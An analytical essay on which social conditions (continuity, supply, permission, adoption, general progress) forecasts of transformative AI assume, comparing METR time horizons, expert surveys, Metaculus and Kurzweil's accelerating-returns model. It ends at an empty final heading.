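# Social and institutional assumptions in forecasts of transformative AI

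## What timeline forecasts claim and what social stability could mean

A forecast of transformative AI estimates when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Most forecasters either ask experts for a date or measure how fast AI has been improving and extrapolate the trend. Both methods involve assumptions about society. The trend will continue only if someone keeps paying for new data centres, and an expert who predicts 2047 has presumably not considered a nuclear war before then. Only some forecasters state these assumptions.

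The claim that forecasts assume stable social progress is too vague to test, because "stable social progress" covers peace, investment, lenient laws, willing customers and rising living standards. A society can have some of these without the others. It helps to know what a forecast claims before separating these conditions.

### The milestones

Forecasters aim at several different targets. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, collect the definitions in use. (Language models drafted most of that review, and the human researchers checked the text and its citations.)

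*Transformative AI*, or TAI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy gave a similar definition in 2016, and forecasters often translate it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is the survey researchers' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey required only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the most loosely defined of these terms. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other writers use it for systems that match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, or for systems that set and pursue complex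 goals without human direction.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about being inside the cloud, but once there they cannot say which step took them in. According to a February 2026 piece in Nature, current systems already qualify as AGI.

What a forecaster has to assume about society depends a good deal on the target. A company could have HLMI running in one building while everyone outside carried on as before. TAI is defined by its effects, so it also requires people to use it. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and social transformation for this reason.

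### A distribution and not a date

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. People often reduce it to the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, but this leaves out much of the information in the distribution.

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author on the scenario *AI 2027*. Ord reproduces the distribution Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Divided by American presidential term, the probability was 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything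 later. Summarizing his forecast as "2028" or even "2030" would badly misrepresent it. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

Forecasters also revise their distributions. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), by November 2026 Kokotajlo was writing that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, looked likely in 2027 after all.

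Forecasters produce these distributions in four main ways. In an *expert survey*, researchers ask people who publish in the field for dates or probabilities. The large survey of 2023 gave a median of 2047 for HLMI, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had given in 2022. On a *forecasting platform* such as Metaculus, thousands of users submit estimates, which the site combines. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033, on criteria easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. In *trend extrapolation*, forecasters measure what AI systems can do, fit a curve and read off a future value.

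*Models of compute* base forecasts on inputs. Compute is the amount of computation used to develop or run AI systems. The modeller estimates how much compute a sufficiently capable system would need, often by analogy with the human brain, then works out when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used this method and reached a median date around 2050. Later analysts using newer data in such models got dates nearer 2030. Tom Davidson's model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research.

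Estimates from surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues think this consistency strengthens the signal. It does somewhat, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because survey respondents and Metaculus users watch the same model releases and read the same compute models. If they all assume continued investment, their agreement cannot show that investment will continue.

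### What a doubling time implies

The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and times them. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents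 usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace may have quickened to a doubling every four months in 2024, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted. Later models fit the faster rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in spring 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours that December, and in May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. From o3 to Mythos is at least three doublings in about thirteen months.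 (METR changed its task suite in between. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 older models on the new suite, the results generally fell within the old margins of error.)

What does a constant doubling time imply? Suppose the horizon is 16 hours today and doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it will be

H(t) = 16 × 2^(t/d) hours.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or just under seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). AI reaches year-long tasks in about 49 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in about 28 months if it doubles every four. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one.

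Suppose the true horizon on the work that matters is a tenth of what the benchmark shows. If the trend holds, correcting for this adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster pace. An error in the doubling time *d* matters more, because it lengthens every remaining doubling.

The formula has no term for money, law or war. But seven doublings at four months each would take more than two years, and a forecaster who sets *d* = 4 assumes, without saying so, that chip deliveries and funding rounds will continue throughout that time and that officials will keep allowing the work.

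### How far to trust the measurements

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, so its chart is unreliable for the newest models. The human times come from people new to the task, who are closer to freelancers than to employees who know the code. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse when the work is messier. In other domains, it found similar exponential growth from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

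*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and some doublings in the historical trend were easier than others.

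On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

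Records from inside the companies suggest an even larger gap between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time on OpenAI's own work was therefore below the two-to-four-hour range in October, while the METR chart had already reached 16 hours in May.

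The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% success. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from the METR chart are 33 and 41 times longer. As Naam points out, exponential growth closes gaps of that size quickly, and even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more serious criticism is that the OpenAI figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would mean that the forecasters have *d* wrong. This criticism deserves to be taken seriously but is not yet proven, because four months is a short run of data and researchers may give their agents harder jobs as they come to trust them.

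Other evidence points towards a shorter *d*. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they concluded that AI development there was going, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this conclusion very well. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If the models are speeding up their own development, the trend may come to depend less on outside support, but if spending explains most of the acceleration, the faster trend will last only as long as investors keep raising their spending.

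### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A builder tells a homeowner that her new kitchen will be ready in six weeks if the tiles arrive on time. This is a *conditional forecast*, which applies only if a stated assumption is true. To decide whether to invite her family for the holidays, the homeowner needs an *all-things-considered forecast*, which accounts for the chance of late tiles and anything else that could affect the finish date.

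The homeowner can calculate her overall chance of a finished kitchen from the builder's conditional estimate. Suppose he is 90% sure of finishing in six weeks if the tiles come on time, which they do in 70% of jobs, and has a 10% chance if they are late. Her overall chance of a kitchen finished in six weeks is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The builder's 90% and the homeowner's 66% are consistent, because only his figure assumes that the tiles come on time.

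Some AI forecasts assume that nothing will interrupt progress, while others account for possible interruptions, and forecasters often don't say which kind they are giving. Some surveys put the condition into the question itself. Someone who says "2032, if nothing gets in the way" may agree about everything with someone who says "2036, all things considered", while two people who both say 2032 may disagree sharply about the technology if only one of them is assuming no interruptions. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes investment, scaling and improvement will continue on roughly their present course. They note that a technical plateau, a shortage of compute, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could end this. Only the plateau is a fact about the technology, and the rest are market or political developments.

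Such events are harder to ignore the further ahead a forecaster looks. Ord's essay for Forethought describes what the world might look like if TAI arrives in 2035. By then, a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading companies, China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips, and double-digit unemployment may have transformed the politics of regulation. A distribution that extends decades past 2035 has to allow for such events, whether or not its author has estimated their probability.

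### Five conditions and four cases

"Stable social progress" could mean any of the following.

- *Continuity*: no catastrophe or collapse halts scientific and industrial activity.
- *Supply*: money, chips, electricity and skilled people keep growing as fast as the trend needs. A steady level is not enough, because an exponential trend in capability has so far gone along with fast-growing inputs.
- *Permission*: governments, companies and the public let development proceed at the technically feasible pace.
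- *Adoption*: firms, professions and public bodies put capable systems to use.
- *General social progress*: living standards, education, health, trust and government improve across a society.

The last of these is closest to what most people would mean by the phrase. Four imaginary cases suggest that the five don't always rise and fall together, so they are worth separating.

| Case | Continuity | Supply | Permission | Adoption | General social progress |
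|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country at war that pours money into research | Holds while laboratories and factories are safe | Holds for favoured fields | Holds | Fast in the military, patchy elsewhere | Fails |
| A rich, peaceful country that bans large training runs | Holds | Holds at first | Fails | Holds for existing systems | Holds |
| An authoritarian state with rising investment and falling freedom | Holds | Holds for now | Holds while the rulers wish it | Holds where the state pushes it | Fails on trust and government, may hold on incomes |
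| A financial crash in an orderly society | Holds | Fails | Holds | Unclear | Falls back on incomes, holds on institutions |

The country at war is a difficult case for the view that AI progress needs a flourishing society. People are dying and living standards are falling, but the research budget is larger than ever, and officials approve projects they would have questioned in peacetime. Physical disruption could still stop the work, such as a strike on the power grid or a blockade that keeps out chips the country can't make for itself. These would be failures of continuity or supply, and government support would do little to offset them.

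The country with the ban has almost everything that people value about stability. Its courts work and its engineers are well paid, but its legislature has decided that nobody may train a very large model. A forecaster who checked only for peace and prosperity would miss the ban. How much the ban matters depends on where the forecast applies. If the forecast concerns the first TAI anywhere, a ban in one country may only move the work abroad, and the permission condition fails only if the ban covers every country able to do the work. If the forecast concerns AI's effects inside that country, the local ban counts for more.

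In the authoritarian state, some parts of general social progress, such as incomes and schooling, may improve while others, such as trust and the quality of government, get worse. This need not slow a state-backed AI programme over a few years, but it might over a few decades, as scientists emigrate and officials learn to hide bad news. The ruler could also order the programme to stop. Supply and permission both hold in this case, but they depend on fewer people than they would in a freer country.

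In a financial crash, AI research remains legal and laboratories stay open. Existing data centres keep running, so AI systems go on working and researchers can still improve them. But inputs stop growing because lenders won't finance the next round of construction. Adoption could rise or fall, because firms short of cash put off new projects but also look for ways to save on wages. A crash confined to AI companies would leave most of society untouched, but could slow AI progress more than a general recession that spared those companies.

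In these cases, general social progress is a poor guide to the pace of AI development. It fails, at least in part, in two places where development goes ahead, and it holds in the one place where the law forbids the largest training runs. These cases are only snapshots, however, and the conditions affect one another over time. A society that stops educating its children will eventually run short of engineers. Which of the five conditions a forecast needs therefore depends partly on how far ahead it looks. A three-year forecast can rely on people who are already trained, whereas a forty-year forecast needs schools that will teach people not yet born. The answer also depends on the milestone, because TAI, unlike HLMI, requires some adoption.

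## The conditions that forecasters state

Survey researchers usually state only one of the five conditions, continuity, in half a sentence at the start of a question. The AI Futures Project has recently begun to state something closer to permission. Metaculus users forecast with no stated condition, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published a median that depends on an entirely different kind of condition. All of them give a year, so their forecasts look comparable even though the stated conditions differ.

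### What the surveys ask respondents to assume

In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled people at a conference on machine intelligence. They asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Thirty-five people answered, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger poll from 2012 and 2013. They wrote to attendees of two sets of conferences, members of a Greek professional association and the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 170 of 549 replied. The median respondent gave HLMI, in the older sense that covered only most professions, a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence strongly influenced the overall median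 of 2040. They supplied 72 of the replies and had a median of 2040, while the medians of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050.

Müller and Bostrom also changed the condition, asking respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This rules out more than the 2011 wording did. For example, a depression that closed half the world's laboratories for a decade would be a major disruption, but it would hardly count as a global catastrophe that halts progress. A careful respondent should therefore have allowed for such a delay in 2011 but could have ignored it two years later.

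AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the main series of surveys since 2016. Its surveys kept the new clause but raised the milestone from most professions to every task. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061; in the 2022 survey, the date was 2059. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that all these estimates depend on science continuing undisrupted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 1,714 people answered the HLMI questions. On the same assumption, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

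Nobody has properly tested how much the clause changes people's answers. The closest thing to a test is an unplanned comparison in the AI Impacts questionnaire, which left the clause out of its question about automating every occupation. Respondents gave much later dates for that question, and Grace and colleagues say that those who expected disruption could conceivably account for some of the difference. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so the gap can't measure the effect of the clause.

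The newest round dates from December 2024, although AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the date for even odds of HLMI had moved earlier again, to 2042. The clause probably still applies to this figure, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions in that round as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, and Portfolio presents 2042 as the next point in the same series. But this is an inference from the project's past practice, since neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts' short announcement mentions a condition.

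Portfolio does mention another limit of the survey. AI Impacts recruited people who had published at any of six academic venues in 2023. It thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies publish at these venues less than they used to.

### What "think feasibility, not adoption" removes

The AI Impacts definition of HLMI ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A respondent who believes that hospitals will take twenty years to buy a machine surgeon should leave those twenty years out of the forecast. The instruction therefore removes the adoption condition, at least for respondents who follow it. It also removes part of the permission condition, because a law against machine surgeons doesn't make them infeasible.

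The meaning of "feasible" determines how much of the permission condition is left. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines the term in its questions about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to, and respondents should ignore whether it would choose to. If a respondent applies this definition to HLMI, then HLMI counts as feasible in 2040 even if every company that could build it that year declines to.

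A ban on all large training runs that begins in 2030 is different, because researchers may then never learn what they would have needed to know to build HLMI in 2040. HLMI would be infeasible in 2040 for political reasons, and the feasibility instruction does not require respondents to ignore this. They might still ignore it because they consider a ban a "major negative disruption" to human scientific activity. They might also decide that it isn't one, since biology, physics and most of computer science would carry on as usual. Both readings seem reasonable, and the survey average presumably combines answers based on each.

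The supply condition is similar, in that respondents to the HLMI question have to guess future funding. "Continues" suggests that research goes on, which is weaker than saying that budgets keep growing as fast as they have. Respondents do think that funding affects progress. When AI Impacts asked some of them in the 2016 survey to imagine that AI research had received half as much funding over the previous decade, the median answer was that there would have been 40% less progress. Supply is also part of the definition of HLMI, because machines have to work more cheaply than people. A system that could do every job but used so much electricity that it cost more than human workers would not qualify, and cheaper chips or electricity might make it qualify without any improvement in its abilities.

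The surveys specify that research continues, exclude adoption, and largely leave assumptions about supply and permission to the respondent. The questions do not mention general social progress. A respondent can answer 2047 while expecting wages to fall and government to get worse throughout, as long as research continues.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI timelines professionally, acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not been clear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. But the forecasters had not thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed that none would occur. Anyone who quoted the group's dates before then could not have known whether the dates allowed for them.

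The group decided that from then on its forecasts would be conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. It considered this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown.

This is a much stronger condition than the one in the surveys. It directly covers permission, since a government that holds development back makes it slower than is feasible. It also covers continuity by implication, because a war that destroyed data centres would have the same effect. Whether it covers supply is less clear. Taken literally, the fastest feasible pace might require a government to spend on AI as it would on a war, but nobody at the AI Futures Project seems to have that in mind. The group instead feeds projections of computing power and staff into its model. One of the forecasters noted in August that the projections had last been updated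 in December and that capital spending now looked likely to be higher. Supply is therefore an estimate within the forecast, and an error in that estimate can make the forecast wrong.

The group's forecasts also depend partly on adoption. The group forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In one of its three methods, the group extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue and guesses how much revenue a company with such a system would have. This method works only if customers keep buying. The group gives more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is less obvious how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

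The "all-things-considered" views in the August update are narrower than the phrase suggests. They adjust the model's results but remain conditional on the fastest feasible pace. One forecaster's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because the model might have unknown flaws. Neither pair of figures allows for a government deciding to slow AI development.

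### Forecasting what will in fact happen

Metaculus, by contrast, does not make its main AGI question conditional on science continuing. The question asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, and it resolves when a system passes a published set of tests. If a war delays the system by ten years, the question resolves ten years later, and users who ignored the possibility of war lose points. The median of about 2033 in early 2026 is therefore supposed to account for every pause, shortage and crash that users consider likely.

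The Metaculus question requires a public announcement, so when it resolves also depends on whether developers are permitted to disclose their system. If a government classified the first such system, HLMI might be feasible in the survey researchers' sense for some time before the question resolved. Adoption hardly matters to the question, since a system can pass the tests without having any customers.

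Metaculus forecasts probably still give too little weight to catastrophes bad enough to shut down Metaculus. A user who correctly predicts one will never collect the points, so the scoring gives users no reason to include such outcomes. This slightly encourages forecasts that are conditional on Metaculus surviving, although users are meant to give all-things-considered ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters, and some of its questions directly concern social effects. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", which implies that people would be using it. For the panel's AGI forecast, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead defined AGI by capability, as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical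 occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

"Assuming that they do" is a condition on the outcome, whereas Müller and Bostrom's clause is a condition on the circumstances, so the two conditions select different sets of futures. Suppose a war in the 2030s sets research back by decades and AGI arrives in 2080. Someone answering Müller and Bostrom should ignore this future because science has been disrupted, but someone on the institute's panel should count it as a late arrival. If the century is instead peaceful but AGI turns out to be too hard and never comes, the panellist leaves that future out. Müller and Bostrom's respondent has to count it, which pushes the date for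 even odds of AGI later.

Conditioning a forecast on the event happening by a cut-off date makes the median earlier or leaves it unchanged, because it removes only the futures in which the event happens later or never. Suppose a panellist gives an 80% chance of recognised AGI by 2100 and a median of 2050 if it happens by then. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, in the year by which her conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The remaining 20% covers wars, permanent bans, technical dead ends and disagreement among panellists about whether AGI has arrived, and readers can't separate these using the two published numbers.

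Müller and Bostrom imposed a similar condition on a small scale, without stating it in the question. Their respondents could answer "never" instead of giving a year, and the published averages exclude those answers. This barely affects the 50% date, since only seven people answered "never". For the 90% date, 28 people did, about one in six, so the median of 2075 describes only respondents who thought HLMI would become 90% likely at some point.

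### Why the medians don't line up

| Forecast | Date for even odds | Stated condition | Which of the five it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 2050 | No global catastrophe halts progress | Continuity |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | Science continues without major negative disruption | Continuity, and arguably a severe failure of supply or permission |
| AI Impacts, 2016 and 2022 surveys | 2061 and 2059 | The same, with "feasibility, not adoption" | The same, and it makes adoption irrelevant |
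| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2047 | The same as in 2022 | The same as in 2022 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | 2042 | Probably the same, but unconfirmed | Probably the same |
| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | Varies by author and milestone | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | Permission, and continuity by implication |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | About 2033 | None | None, so forecasters must allow for failures themselves |
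| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050 (experts) | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | None, because the condition is on the outcome |

The forecast was 2050 for both Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents and the institute's experts, and 2047 for both the 2023 survey's respondents and the institute's superforecasters. The two 2047 forecasts do not show a consensus, because they are for different events under different conditions. In the 2023 survey, 2047 is the date for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, assuming that science continues without disruption. The superforecasters' date covers only non-physical work and allows for disruption, but it assumes that AGI arrives this century and that a panel recognises it.

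Changing a question's wording can also shift forecasts more than changing the condition. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Müller and Bostrom used only the first format, which produces earlier dates. In that format, the 2023 date would have been about 2040, the same as theirs. The seven-year difference between the surveys therefore disappears, even though the 2023 milestone was much harder. This suggests that researchers had become more optimistic than the published dates indicate.

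The methods of averaging differ too. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that people named. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A minority who think HLMI is centuries away can lower an averaged curve without changing a median.

Correcting for all this would take information that the surveys mostly didn't collect. To compare a survey date with a Metaculus date, a reader needs at least the respondents' own estimate of the chance of a major disruption. Müller and Bostrom asked four questions about AI, none of them about the chance of such a disruption.

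### Should forecasters condition at all?

There is a good case for asking AI researchers to leave events such as war out of their forecasts. As Grace and colleagues point out, these researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect the course of AI. If they also had to account for a possible invasion of Taiwan, their forecasts would mix a specialist's guess about machine learning with an amateur's guess about war, and nobody could separate the two afterwards. It is better to get the chance of war from someone who studies wars.

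The AI Futures Project has another reason available, which seems to me the stronger one for its purposes.

A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. It can't learn that from a date that already includes a 40% chance of government action, and such a date would change every time officials changed their minds. The group also publishes policy proposals, and it has adapted its model to estimate how limits on computing power would affect the pace of development. It needs a baseline without the limits for that comparison.

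The condition can get lost when a forecast is summarised. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives even odds of HLMI "around 2040-2050" and omits the condition. Sarma and colleagues also omit it when they summarise the 2023 survey and give the date as 2047. VentureBeat included the condition in its article on that survey but not in the headline, which is the part most people read. Officials who plan around such a date may believe that the experts allowed for wars and crashes, although the experts were instructed not to.

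The harm from omitting a condition depends on which one is omitted. Leaving out the continuity clause matters little for a near-term date. Leaving out the AI Futures Project's condition is a worse mistake, even in the short run, because governments and companies can deliberately slow development, and a reader who takes the group's dates as unconditional predictions assumes that they won't.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If an automated coder fails to appear by 2030 and some company has paused its training runs for a few months, the forecasters can say, perhaps correctly, that development did not go as fast as was feasible. A Metaculus user can't defend a missed forecast that way. To check the forecasters' claim, someone would have to estimate how much the pause delayed development, and the forecasters themselves are often best placed to do that.

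These objections apply to publishing a conditional date alone, not to asking the conditional question. A forecaster can meet most of them by giving the probability of the condition next to the date and saying in advance what would show that the condition had failed. It also helps to state the condition in the same sentence as the forecast. Grace and colleagues began the relevant sentence of their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted", and VentureBeat's reporter repeated the phrase almost word for word in the article.

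## Whether technology trends continue through wars and depressions

Forecasters could reasonably ignore wars and crashes when extrapolating a trend if similar trends had continued unchanged through the worst of them. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known case that they have. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argues that technology improves exponentially, that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing, and that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence within a few decades. His main evidence is a chart of how much calculation a dollar has bought since the 1890 US census. At *Transcendent Man LIVE*, an event about his ideas, he pointed out that the curve had been "smooth and predictable" through both world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression.

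The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson went further in a talk given in the middle of a recession, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), telling students that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". Kurzweil also uses his law to predict when AI will reach particular milestones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he expects researchers to build an AI that can pass as human by 2029, and has bet $20,000 on it.

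A forecaster who wants to ignore future shocks on these grounds needs three premises.

1. The curve was smooth, so the wars and the Depression made no noticeable difference to it.
2. Those shocks were as severe as any that a forecaster needs to expect.
3. Whatever drove the curve for computing also drives AI.

A worse shock could still stop progress. AI might also be more fragile than the calculating machines of the 1930s if it depends on different things.

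### The model behind the curve

Kurzweil's explanation is that each generation of technology helps to build the next. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors' design. He turned this idea into equations in an appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

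V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Knowledge then grows at the constant rate c₁c₂, whatever the economy is doing. But Kurzweil goes on to add N, the resources that people devote to computation, which he assumes also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW.

The growth rate is now c₁c₂N, which rises as spending rises. This is how he gets growth that is faster than exponential.

The second version includes the supply condition. Suppose computing power has been doubling every two years and a depression halves N for five years. The doubling time becomes four years, so computing power doubles 1.25 times in those five years instead of 2.5, which leaves it behind by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Kurzweil says that after a recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been. Even if N does the same, W stays behind by the same factor, because nothing in the equations makes up for the lost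 growth. On Kurzweil's model, a depression should therefore do lasting damage to technology, and the question is whether that damage would be visible on his chart.

### How smooth was it?

The roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a similar chart, writes in *ROBOT* (1998) that the speed of calculating machines rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. That is about ten doublings in the first forty years and twenty in the next forty, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. Moravec says the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the Second World War. If so, the war made the curve steeper. Kurzweil could reply that his law predicts acceleration anyway, and he gives similar figures (a doubling every three years early in the century and every two in the middle). With so few machines to plot in any one decade, it is hard to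 tell steady acceleration from a wartime jump.

The data from the chip era look more solid, but Ilkka Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the regularity is partly a product of changing definitions. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to counting components on the most complex chip available and predicted a doubling every two years. Other people later applied "Moore's law" to the number of transistors, then to processor power, then to computing power at a fixed cost, usually with a doubling time of 18 months. An article from the Electrochemical Society quotes Moore as saying that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that makes a roughly straight line on semi-log paper.

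Tuomi also goes through the arithmetic of Moore's 1975 talk. Moore had predicted 65,000 components on a chip by that year, and his calculations assumed a chip with 64,000. But the chip he cited stored 16,384 bits, and he had plotted it at about 32,000 components. Intel's first 64-kilobit device came out in 1979. The prediction, which became famous for its accuracy, was therefore off by a factor of two to four, depending on what counts as a component.

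Kurzweil has a good answer to the complaint about definitions. His curve measures calculations per dollar, from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits, so it matters little whether Moore was counting components or transistors. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls this measure perfectly reasonable, since most people care about how much computing they can buy.

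The answer is weaker against the complaint that people choose which data to show. MIRI points out that clock speed, the rate at which a processor carries out its basic steps, stopped improving exponentially in 2004 and fell well short of the projection for 2001 to 2016 that Kurzweil had taken from an industry report. Anyone who now plots calculations per dollar has picked a measure that continued to grow exponentially. Even that measure may have fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter post, says the figure was short by two orders of magnitude, according to Kurzweil's own later data. If that is right, calculations per dollar fell between six and seven doublings short during a period without a world war.

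### What a five-year halt looks like

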